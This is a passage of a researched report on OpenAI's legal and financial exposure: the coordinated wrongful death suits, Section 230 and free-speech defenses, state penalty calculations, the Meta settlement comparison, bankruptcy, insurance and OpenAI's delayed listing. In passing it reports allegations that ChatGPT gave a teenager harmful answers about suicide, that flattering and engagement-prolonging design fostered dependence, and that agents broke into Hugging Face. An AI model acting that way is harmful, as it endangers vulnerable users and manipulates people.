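No court has publicly ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death, and no trial date is public. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 cases, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The cases share the question of whether GPT-4o, the model the users had talked to, was defective, as explained in *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law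 Project, one of the Raines' representatives.

Another case may test the defenses sooner. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI faces a separate state suit over the mother's death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg declined to halt the federal case while the state suit proceeded, because he doubted that the state court would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death.

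### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, says that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A person defamed in a Facebook comment can therefore sue the commenter but usually not Facebook. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*, an aggregator's summary, lists Section 230 among OpenAI's defenses in *Raine*, although Bloomberg Law and Kang led their reports with causation and misuse.

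To use Section 230 as a defense, OpenAI has to argue that ChatGPT's answers are information provided by someone else. It can argue that the model learned from text written by others and responds to what the user types. But under the law, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, and ChatGPT composes a new answer each time, including the answers that the Raines complain about.

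In *Bouck*, a federal judge in California took a step toward that view by letting claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's AI tools can make the platform a "creator" of unlawful content, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The firm cautions that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that higher courts may never adopt the theory.

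Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 than OpenAI does because their users write the posts, but they have still lost on it when plaintiffs attacked the design of the product. In November 2025 a California judge rejected the defense and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). In February 2026 another California judge tentatively rejected it in the state's suit against TikTok over algorithms that keep children scrolling (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). The eight states make a similar claim about dependence.

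The law gives OpenAI even less protection against the deception claims, because those concern the company's own statements in its advertisements, age ratings and blog posts.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or restrict speech, including by making someone pay damages for it. A chatbot's maker can argue that the answers are its own expression, or that users have a right to receive them. The first argument conflicts with a Section 230 defense, which requires OpenAI to argue that the words are somebody else's. Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge will notice the conflict between these two.

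The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother brought the case after her son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a "Game of Thrones" character, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that the company and its co-defendant Google "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM (large language model) are ...", as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

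Conway left that question open, but she accepted part of the defense in principle by finding that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. Conway's decision doesn't bind other courts, including the state court that is handling Florida's suit.

OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow replied that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She can best counter the defense by challenging OpenAI's actions, such as releasing a model without enough testing, rather than ChatGPT's words.

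Free speech is a poor defense to a charge of false advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. It is a stronger defense against some of the orders the states want. An order to correct OpenAI's advertisements would raise few problems, but one that kept every minor in Florida off ChatGPT would also cut off homework help and health information. The Supreme Court has protected minors' access to speech before, as when it struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games in 2011. A judge who thinks ChatGPT is dangerous might therefore prefer an order about specific features, such as alerts or age checks.

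*Garcia* also matters to Sam Altman personally. Conway kept Character.AI's two founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on the mother's side. Florida similarly alleges that Altman took part personally. However, Conway decided only that her court had jurisdiction over the founders, not that they had done anything wrong.

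### Safety claims as opinion

OpenAI can argue that its general statements about safety are puffery, which is boasting that consumer law allows because no reasonable buyer would take it as a checkable fact. A seller can call its coffee the best in town, for example. OpenAI can also argue that the statements describe its aims and don't promise a particular result.

How well this defense works depends on the statement. The Florida Attorney General quotes a wide range of statements, and the eight states also cite the app's age ratings.

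| What OpenAI said | Could a court check it? |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Hardly, since it describes a goal |
| ChatGPT is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Only loosely, since few people would take it literally |
| ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default | Partly, by testing the default settings |
| The app is suitable for ages 12 or 13 and over | Partly, by comparing its answers with the rating's criteria |
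| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Yes, by repeating the test |

The states' best material is OpenAI's claims about defaults and age ratings, which a court can compare with how ChatGPT behaved. The statement that is easiest to check has nothing to do with safety and may well be true. The one that sounds most like a promise to the public is the hardest to check.

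Context can also give a vague phrase more meaning. The word "safe" means little in a mission statement, but beside a list of controls on a page for parents, it suggests that the controls work.

OpenAI cannot use puffery to answer a claim about what it left out. Florida complains that advertisements showing ChatGPT running a 2,000-acre farm or helping with health care never mention that it can be wrong. OpenAI can point out that when users type a question, they see a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Whether that notice is enough may depend on how much the advertisements encouraged people to trust the answers.

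Kentucky had used both kinds of claim against Character.AI, in the first suit by a state against a chatbot company. It alleged that the company called its service safe and appropriate for minors, and failed to disclose that the service might assure children its chatbots were real. In Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm with a practice in state attorney general investigations, described the suit as a template for other states. They wrote the article in May, before Florida or the eight states sued OpenAI.

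In *Garcia*, Conway refused to dismiss a claim under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Uthmeier is now using the same statute against OpenAI. The ruling helps Florida by showing that such a claim can survive a first challenge, but the court will need to examine each of OpenAI's statements separately.

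### Whether new safeguards help or hurt

OpenAI's main public answer to the states is that it keeps adding protections. In court, this helps most against an injunction, because a judge deciding whether to order changes will consider what ChatGPT does now, and OpenAI can argue that it already does what the order would require. The states can reply that OpenAI could later remove safeguards it adopted voluntarily. Both sides could resolve this dispute by making the existing protections part of an enforceable agreement, which would cost OpenAI less than building new ones.

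A judge may consider a company's efforts to fix a problem when setting the penalty, but new safeguards do not excuse a false statement made in 2025. Plaintiffs will also ask why the protections came so late. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying it hoped to improve its safeguards, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It launched parental controls a month later. A jury could easily conclude that OpenAI could have introduced these protections while Adam was alive.

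Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits that argument. When a defendant takes a measure after an injury, and the measure would have made that injury less likely, a plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. Most states have a similar rule. These rules exist because companies would hesitate to make repairs that could be used against them as admissions of fault.

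The rule has several gaps, and some of them matter to OpenAI:

- It covers only measures taken after the injury in question. Parental controls came after Adam Raine's death in April 2025, but they were already in place for anyone harmed in 2026.
- A plaintiff can use a later measure for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant disputes that, or contradicting a witness. If an OpenAI engineer testified that nobody could have made ChatGPT safer in early 2025, the Raines' lawyers could ask about the changes made that autumn.
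- California's version does not apply to strict product liability. The state's supreme court decided this in *Ault v. International Harvester* in 1974, and strict liability is one of the Raines' claims.
- It limits what a jury hears, and usually not what the other side can demand before trial. The states can still ask for the internal discussions that led to each new safeguard.

It is less certain how the rule applies to a deception case. A state might offer the August 2026 changes as evidence that earlier assurances to parents were untrue. OpenAI would argue this is just another way of proving culpable conduct.

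OpenAI also has to decide whether it wants the rule's protection. If it cites ChatGPT for Teens to show a jury that it takes children's safety seriously, the judge will probably let the other side ask what the product lacked before. OpenAI's lawyers may have to give up that argument, which its spokespeople have made more often than any other, to keep the later safeguards out of a trial about an earlier death.

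## How large the bill could be

The civil penalties in the eight suits will depend on the amount a judge sets per violation and the number of violations the court finds. State law limits the amount per violation but mostly leaves the number of violations open. Depending on the count, the same conduct could cost OpenAI a few hundred thousand dollars or several billion.

### The maximum penalty in each state

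Nebraska is seeking the most, $50,000 per violation, while Iowa is seeking $40,000 and Idaho $5,000, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Stan reports that Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The other figures in the table are the limits set by state law. A dash means the general penalty clause contains no increase.

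| State | Maximum per violation of the general consumer law | Increase, or penalty under a separate law |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $10,000, for willful violations | – |
| Arkansas | $10,000 | Another $10,000 for harm to an older or disabled person |
| Idaho | $5,000 | – |
| Iowa | $40,000 | Another $5,000 for violations against older people |
| Kansas | $10,000 | Another $10,000 for violations against older people, disabled people or veterans |
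| Montana | $10,000, for willful violations | $7,500 under the state privacy law |
| Nebraska | $2,000 | $50,000 under the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
| West Virginia | $5,000, for repeated and willful violations | – |

Nebraska's $50,000 penalty applies only to breaches of its design law for services used by minors. That law took effect in January 2026, so the state cannot use it to punish anything OpenAI did in 2025. Nebraska's general consumer law has the lowest penalty limit among the eight states.

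The attorneys general have talked mostly about children, but the increases mainly protect older people. Iowa is already trying to use its increase. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, notes that Iowa's petition describes harm to older residents and accuses OpenAI of targeting seniors, partly through events that teach them to use AI.

Arizona, Montana and West Virginia can collect penalties under their general laws only if they prove that OpenAI acted willfully. West Virginia's attorney general and three others have called the company's conduct willful and reckless, according to Carolino, but they have not yet proved it.

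### What counts as one violation

A court could count each misleading statement, each user who received it, or each conversation in which ChatGPT gave a harmful answer as a violation. The example here uses Arkansas because its $10,000 limit makes the arithmetic simple. The numbers of statements and users are invented.

The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a jury finds that OpenAI made 20 misleading statements about safety in its app listing, advertisements and help pages, and suppose 600,000 people in Arkansas, about one resident in five, used ChatGPT after OpenAI made those statements. The maximum is $200,000 if each statement is one violation, but $6 billion, or 30,000 times as much, if each user is one violation.

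Counting conversations suits the allegations about harm better than those about deception. If the state proved that ChatGPT gave dangerous answers in 5,000 conversations with people in Arkansas, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. OpenAI keeps records of many of its users' conversations, so a state that obtained them could count violations more precisely than usual, though deleted chats would leave gaps. In most advertising cases, nobody knows exactly who saw a claim or what happened next.

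Iowa's statute partly settles the question in OpenAI's favor, because merely repeating a course of conduct to more than one person does not make it several violations. For the same 20 statements, Iowa's maximum would be about $800,000 before any increase for older victims, even though its penalty per violation is four times Arkansas's. The state could try to raise the count by showing that OpenAI did many different things wrong, but the number of Iowans who use ChatGPT would not raise it by itself.

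States can also count violations by legal theory. Arizona's complaint, as Zweifel-Keegan summarizes it, includes separate claims over false statements about safety, undisclosed features that foster dependence, an unsafe design, unlicensed professional advice and poorly secured testing. Arizona could seek a penalty under each theory for the same user. OpenAI would probably reply that misleading a person about safety is one violation, however many ways the state describes it.

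### How judges bring the totals down

The statutory figures are maximums, and a judge can set a much lower amount. Judges commonly consider how serious the conduct was, whether the company acted in good faith, what it gained and what it can afford to pay. The Eighth Amendment also forbids excessive fines, and since 2019 the Supreme Court has applied that limit to the states. A company can therefore argue that a penalty is grossly out of proportion to the wrong, even if it was calculated correctly.

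In 2014 the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out about $1.2 billion in penalties against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over its marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic drug. An Arkansas judge had imposed them in 2012, mostly by charging $5,000 for each of about 239,000 prescriptions under a Medicaid fraud law. The judge also imposed a penalty under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which Arkansas is now using against OpenAI. That penalty was based on the number of letters sent to doctors and came to only about $11 million. The Supreme Court held that the Medicaid provision did not apply to the company and that the jury in the deception case had heard evidence it should not have.

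An appeals court can uphold a penalty based on a large number of violations if the evidence supports that number. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. It struck down another $42 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales representatives told doctors in conversation. A state that wants to count ChatGPT conversations as violations would likewise need evidence of what the chatbot wrote, which a total number of users would not provide.

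The gap between the theoretical maximum and what companies pay is similar in private claims. *AI's existential legal crisis* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers as the largest copyright settlement in history. It covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. Federal law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, so Anthropic paid 2% of a theoretical maximum of about $75 billion.

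### Meta's settlement with the states

Commentators most often compare the OpenAI suits with the states' litigation against Meta. In 2023, attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state, Levy reports. It also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to both platforms.

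Meta settled after losing two jury trials. In a case New Mexico brought alone, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The verdicts gave Meta a reason to settle rather than risk more trials, and showed the other states that a jury might accept their argument.

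Reports differ on the size of the settlement. Levy puts it at $18 billion, and the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World gives $16.7 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* gives "up to $18 billion", which implies part of the money depends on conditions. The lower figure could be the unconditional part, or cover a smaller group of claimants, since the blog attributes the case to Colorado, New Jersey and Kentucky. Neither Levy nor the blogger explains the difference, so both explanations are guesses.

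Large settlements with many governments often set a maximum payment rather than a fixed one. In the 2022 national opioid settlement, for instance, three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the final amount depended on how many states and local governments took part.

Levy and the blogger also leave out the payment schedule, which affects the real cost. If Meta paid $18 billion in ten equal annual installments, starting in a year, and could earn 8% a year on the money it had not yet paid, the settlement would cost it about $12 billion in today's money. The schedule would matter even more to a company short of cash than it does to Meta.

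The $942 million that some coverage mentions alongside the settlement comes entirely from New Mexico's separate case. Only 40% of it is civil penalties, the $375 million from the jury. The other $567 million is relief that a judge ordered in August.

New Mexico's statute allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury in the Meta case must have found at least 75,000 violations. That is far more than the number of public statements Meta could have made about child safety, but probably only about a sixth of the number of children in the state. The verdict gives the eight states some support for a count in the tens of thousands, though it does not bind juries in other states.

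The limit per violation does not apply to every payment a judge can order. Some of the states, including Arkansas, allege public nuisance as well as deception, and a judge who finds a nuisance can order a company to pay for repairing the harm. That money could fund counseling or school programs, and the amount would be based on what the programs cost rather than on the number of violations.

### What Meta's bill implies for OpenAI

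Meta's payments give a rough idea of what OpenAI might pay the eight states, which have about 24 million residents in total. The table divides each payment by the population it covered and multiplies the result by 24 million. This assumes that OpenAI would pay the same amount per resident as Meta, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Basis | Meta's cost per resident | Same rate in the eight states |
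|---|---|---|
| Settlement with nearly every state, $18 billion | About $55 | $1.3 billion |
| New Mexico jury's penalties, $375 million | About $175 | $4.2 billion |
| New Mexico total, $942 million | About $440 | $10.6 billion |

The eightfold range mostly reflects the difference between settling and losing at trial. New Mexico won much more per resident at trial than the other states received through the settlement. If the eight states are as willing to go to trial, OpenAI may find it harder to settle at the lower rate. Because the states sued separately, OpenAI would need eight agreements, and an early verdict against the company in one state would raise the cost of settling with the others.

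The comparison is strongest on legal theory, because the states are using the same kind of statute to accuse another technology company of promoting a product as safe when it knew the product was harming children.

The comparison with Meta fails so far on the number of states, because 42 attorneys general took part in the litigation against Meta and eight sued OpenAI in October. The Texas attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. With Florida, at least ten states are now suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Texas and Florida have about 55 million residents, more than twice as many as the eight states, so at $55 per resident they would add about $3 billion. If the 42 states investigating OpenAI all sued, the company could face a demand as large as the one Meta settled.

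The federal government could also add to the bill. Zweifel-Keegan cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on the day the eight states sued. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The commission can seek more than $50,000 per violation of the federal children's privacy law that Florida cites, although a request for documents does not mean it will.

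The states also have less evidence against OpenAI than they had against Meta when it settled, after almost three years of litigation. The eight complaints against OpenAI rely on a shared collection of chat logs and whistleblower accounts, which Zweifel-Keegan calls limited. OpenAI has not yet had to give these states its internal records. Those records could raise the price of a settlement if they show that executives ignored warnings, or lower it if they show the company acted on them.

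Iowa's own lawyers recognized how uncertain the case was. In a letter dated 29 April, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office called the claims "novel and complex" and said that no court had yet issued a final judgment on such claims. It also proposed a contingent fee, under which the firm receives a share of any money it recovers and nothing if it loses. This lets a state with a small legal staff pursue a rich company for years at little cost, but it also gives the firm a reason to prefer a settlement with a large payment to one that mainly changes the product.

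The two companies differ most in their ability to pay. Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025, so even $18 billion is less than four months' profit. OpenAI is losing money and would have to pay from cash that investors supplied for other purposes. A payment of the same size is therefore more dangerous to OpenAI, but this may also reduce what the states can get. A state gains little from a judgment that the defendant cannot pay, so it might accept a smaller sum over a longer period.

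### Whether bankruptcy is "on the table"

The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World draws the most alarming conclusion about these suits, that bankruptcy is now "on the table" for OpenAI. The blogger argues that the company could owe an enormous sum if it loses only one or two of its more than 100 cases, so any lawyer would at least consider how a bankruptcy might work. The post adds that some analysts already expected OpenAI to face a funding crisis by 2027, before counting any legal liability.

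The blogger's main precedent is Johnson & Johnson, which has faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc baby powder caused cancer. One of its units filed for bankruptcy to deal with liabilities that the blogger puts at $1 billion to $10 billion, and the company later agreed to settle for up to $5.5 billion. The blogger thinks OpenAI's damages could be much higher.

The number of suits only weakly supports that view. Dozens of them concern the Tumbler Ridge shooting and could fail together. Others may fail on causation or settle for modest sums. Estimating what OpenAI might owe requires the chance of losing each case and the likely award, and neither is known. A hundred cases, each with a 10% chance of losing $20 million, would have an expected cost of $200 million, compared with $2 billion for a single case with the same chance of losing $20 billion. The blogger's point about one or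 two catastrophic losses is therefore much stronger than the point about 100 suits.

Johnson & Johnson itself also never went bankrupt over talc, which makes the comparison less frightening. In 2021 it moved its talc liabilities into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy while the parent company continued to sell drugs and medical devices. It wanted to settle all the claims in one court without risking the rest of the business. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary could draw on the parent's money and so was not in financial distress. Two further attempts failed, the last in March 2025.

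OpenAI would have difficulty copying this plan. Johnson & Johnson could promise its subsidiary tens of billions of dollars because it had profitable businesses to pay for them. OpenAI's liabilities arise from ChatGPT, its main business, and the states have sued several of its companies. Eight are defendants in Arkansas alone, according to Stan. If OpenAI itself filed for bankruptcy, it might be able to show financial distress more easily than the talc subsidiary did. But its creditors would be paid before its shareholders, who could lose everything. Because OpenAI hopes to sell shares to the public, it has a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy.

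Texaco is a better precedent for the blogger's argument. In 1985 a Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil more than $10 billion because Texaco had interfered with its purchase of another company. Texaco was solvent, but it could not post the bond it needed to stop Pennzoil from seizing its assets during an appeal. It filed for bankruptcy in 1987, settled for $3 billion and left bankruptcy the following year. A single verdict could put similar pressure on OpenAI if it came when the company was short of cash. But most states have since limited the size of appeal bonds, which makes a repeat less likely.

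Bankruptcy would also help OpenAI less against the states than against private plaintiffs. Filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits, but governments can continue to enforce consumer protection laws. The eight states could still seek injunctions and ask a court to decide how much OpenAI owes, although they could not collect the money outside the bankruptcy. Some of that debt might survive the bankruptcy. A corporation that reorganizes can normally shed old debts, except certain debts to governments that arise from fraud. The states would argue that this exception covers their deception claims. OpenAI could answer that it doesn't cover penalties, because a penalty is a punishment and not money the company obtained by fraud.

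A bankruptcy filing by OpenAI would not necessarily protect Altman either, whom Florida and Texas have sued personally. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a reorganization plan cannot block lawsuits against people who have not filed for bankruptcy themselves unless the claimants consent.

Based on the figures from the Meta litigation, the eight suits alone are unlikely to bankrupt OpenAI. A bill of $1 billion to $4 billion would hurt, but the company could probably spread it over several years. Bankruptcy becomes plausible if OpenAI suffers several large losses at once while investors refuse to provide more money. Lawsuits could contribute by scaring investors, even before OpenAI loses one.

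### More and less danger

VandeHei and Allen see the AI companies' own warnings as a particular legal risk for them. Product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a harm, and punitive damages often depend on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. Altman has warned the public about AI for years. A plaintiff's lawyer could read those warnings to a jury and then ask why OpenAI offered ChatGPT to teenagers. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candor as a result, which would be bad for safety.

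General warnings about AI may be of limited use to plaintiffs. A speech about the risk of AI escaping human control does not prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would give a 16-year-old harmful answers about suicide. An internal test that recorded such answers would be much better evidence. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for actual harm, so a plaintiff with a small proven loss cannot normally win billions.

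VandeHei and Allen also give the opposing view that the companies may escape the worst liability because they spoke openly about the dangers and tried to protect users. Those warnings could help OpenAI against the charge of deception, but only if parents were likely to see them.

In June, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) suggested that AI companies have fewer defenses than social media companies did. That is probably right about Section 230, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. The comparison with tobacco is weaker on finances. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and they recovered much of the cost by raising prices. OpenAI could not do that as easily, because most people use ChatGPT without paying, and those who pay could switch to a competitor with no settlement to fund.

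Businesses may also bring claims against OpenAI over its agents. The chief technology officer of a large hedge fund told VandeHei and Allen that if an agent breached his firm's systems, he would call his general counsel first. A company can document its losses from a break-in more easily than a family can prove that a chatbot caused a death, and it has the money to pursue the case.

### Insurance and the missing liability shield

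Insurers are unlikely to pay much of whatever the states win. Liability insurance normally covers injuries, property damage and the cost of defending a lawsuit. Civil penalties are a punishment, and many policies exclude them. Some state laws also forbid insurers to cover them. California, where OpenAI is based, bars insurers from paying for losses that a policyholder causes willfully. So if Arizona proves the willful violation it needs for a penalty, it will also give OpenAI's insurers a reason to refuse to pay.

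Insurance is more useful against private injury suits that allege negligence, but insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to general liability policies. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than a quarter of the lowest estimate in the table based on Meta's payments.

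OpenAI cannot count on the federal government to limit its liability either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI companies would have "no liability shield" for safety risks, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World cites among the reasons for OpenAI to consider bankruptcy. A liability shield is a law that protects an industry from some lawsuits or limits what it must pay. Congress has given one to the nuclear power industry by capping what its companies owe after an accident.

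Bessent's remark mainly gives investors reason not to expect the administration to rescue OpenAI from its lawsuits. It does not increase what the company owes, since AI companies had no liability shield before he spoke. Congress could still pass one. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have also said that AI companies are responsible for making their products safe, according to VandeHei and Allen. A broad shield therefore looks unlikely for now.

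### The cost of court-ordered changes

Injunctions could cost OpenAI more than the one-time penalties, because an injunction can reduce revenue for years. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a legal newsletter by theinnovationattorney, calls limits on the product the "more consequential risk".

The orders the states want differ greatly in cost. Better alerts for parents and more accurate break reminders would be cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Iowa also wants OpenAI to verify users' ages and get their informed consent before collecting sensitive personal information, Radar Digital reports. Checking documents costs money, but OpenAI would lose more from adults who leave rather than show a chatbot company their face or passport.

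Montana's privacy law could apply to features that make ChatGPT more engaging. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, it requires consent before a company uses a design feature that significantly extends a minor's use of a service, and parents must give that consent for younger children. If a court decided that ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users or end answers with a question was such a feature, OpenAI would have to get consent or remove it for minors in Montana. OpenAI earns little directly from most teenagers, but it would lose some of the habits of use that lead them to pay as adults.

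Iowa's demand that OpenAI delete all the data it obtained from residents before the ruling is harder to price. OpenAI could delete stored conversations fairly easily, but it may already have used some of them to train its models, and nobody can delete one state's conversations from a trained model the way they delete files. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy any algorithms it had built with data improperly collected from children, in a settlement with a penalty of only $1.5 million. If an Iowa court ordered the same for ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to retrain its main models. But a judge would have good reason to refuse, because Iowans' conversations are probably a tiny part of the training data.

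The most expensive requests concern research. Idaho wants to stop OpenAI from deploying advanced models or continuing to test them outside secure environments unless an independent party verifies the safeguards, according to Radar Digital. Iowa and Arkansas want similar limits on testing. OpenAI develops its models for the whole world and could not pause a model's testing only for Idaho, so an order from one county court could delay a product in every market.

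Such a delay could cost more than the fines. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $30 billion and loses 10% of its customers to competitors during a six-month pause. Its revenue would be $3 billion a year lower until it won them back. If that took three years, the pause would cost $9 billion, more than twice the $4.2 billion in fines for all eight states at the New Mexico jury's rate.

The states are also least likely to win these orders. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were skeptical that anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster before it happens. Courts usually want proof of specific, imminent harm, and a general fear of advanced AI is not enough. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the states more concrete evidence, but it supports an order to test agents securely better than it supports a ban on testing them. OpenAI could also argue that the Constitution limits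 a state's power to control research in California, and ask a higher court to suspend the order during an appeal.

The states' requests for limits on research may still affect the terms of a settlement. OpenAI could offer more money, or agree to make its existing protections for teenagers legally binding, if the states dropped these requests. They are the only part of the suits that could slow the company's development of new models, and even a small chance of a long pause could make the trade worthwhile for OpenAI.

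## June to December 2026: the delayed listing and what investors must be told

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI found it harder to raise the investor money it would need for a large settlement, while it postponed the share sale that could bring in much more.

### How the listing moved to 2027

On 25 June, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its draft IPO papers, Bloomberg reported that the company might wait until 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) attributed this to volatility in technology stocks. According to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026), Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI had not yet met potential IPO investors or set a date. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that expected to own about $65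 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13% on the news.

In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Altman said of the timing, "I would say not 2026," in an interview with Fortune on 11 September (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

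Meanwhile, OpenAI sought private funding. In March it had closed a funding round with $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and on 30 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now wanted about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). A week later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had received about $11 billion, and a source confirmed this to Reuters.

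On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to join the round and expected to list in the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) summarizes that report. Altman had already ruled out 2026, so OpenAI had narrowed the date to a six-month window rather than postponed the listing, as the headlines said.

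OpenAI is having trouble raising money, more because investors are resisting a steep price than because they are abandoning the company. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), one financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". But even the reduced valuation is 47% higher than in March and exceeds the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted in June.

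### OpenAI's finances in early December

OpenAI is privately held and does not publish its accounts. The public knows about its finances through press reports, most of which rely on unnamed sources.

| Figure | First reported by | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of about $50 billion, flat for two months | Wall Street Journal | Unnamed sources |
| Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | The Information and Bloomberg | Unnamed people familiar with the results |
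| Third-quarter adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Wall Street Journal | Documents its reporter saw |
| Third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion | Financial Times | An article that drew on six unnamed people |
| Cash use of $45 billion in 2026 | The Information | OpenAI's unpublished forecast |
| $130 billion on the balance sheet | Fortune | One unnamed source |

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it measures pace rather than money earned. OpenAI adds a yearly projection of customers' usage to what active subscriptions bring in, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. November's annualized revenue of $50 billion was about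 20% below OpenAI's internal target, and the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model.

OpenAI's actual 2026 revenue will be much lower. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, which implies about $22 billion for the first nine months. A fourth quarter at November's pace would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $35 billion, which matches OpenAI's own estimate for the year. But the company has also told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027, more than double a full year's revenue at November's pace.

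Both loss figures are for the same quarter. The $13.5 billion includes pay in shares, which companies usually leave out of adjusted figures, and this probably explains most of the $2.6 billion difference. On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 in the second quarter. The loss still grew in dollars because the company grew. In all of 2025, OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of about $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

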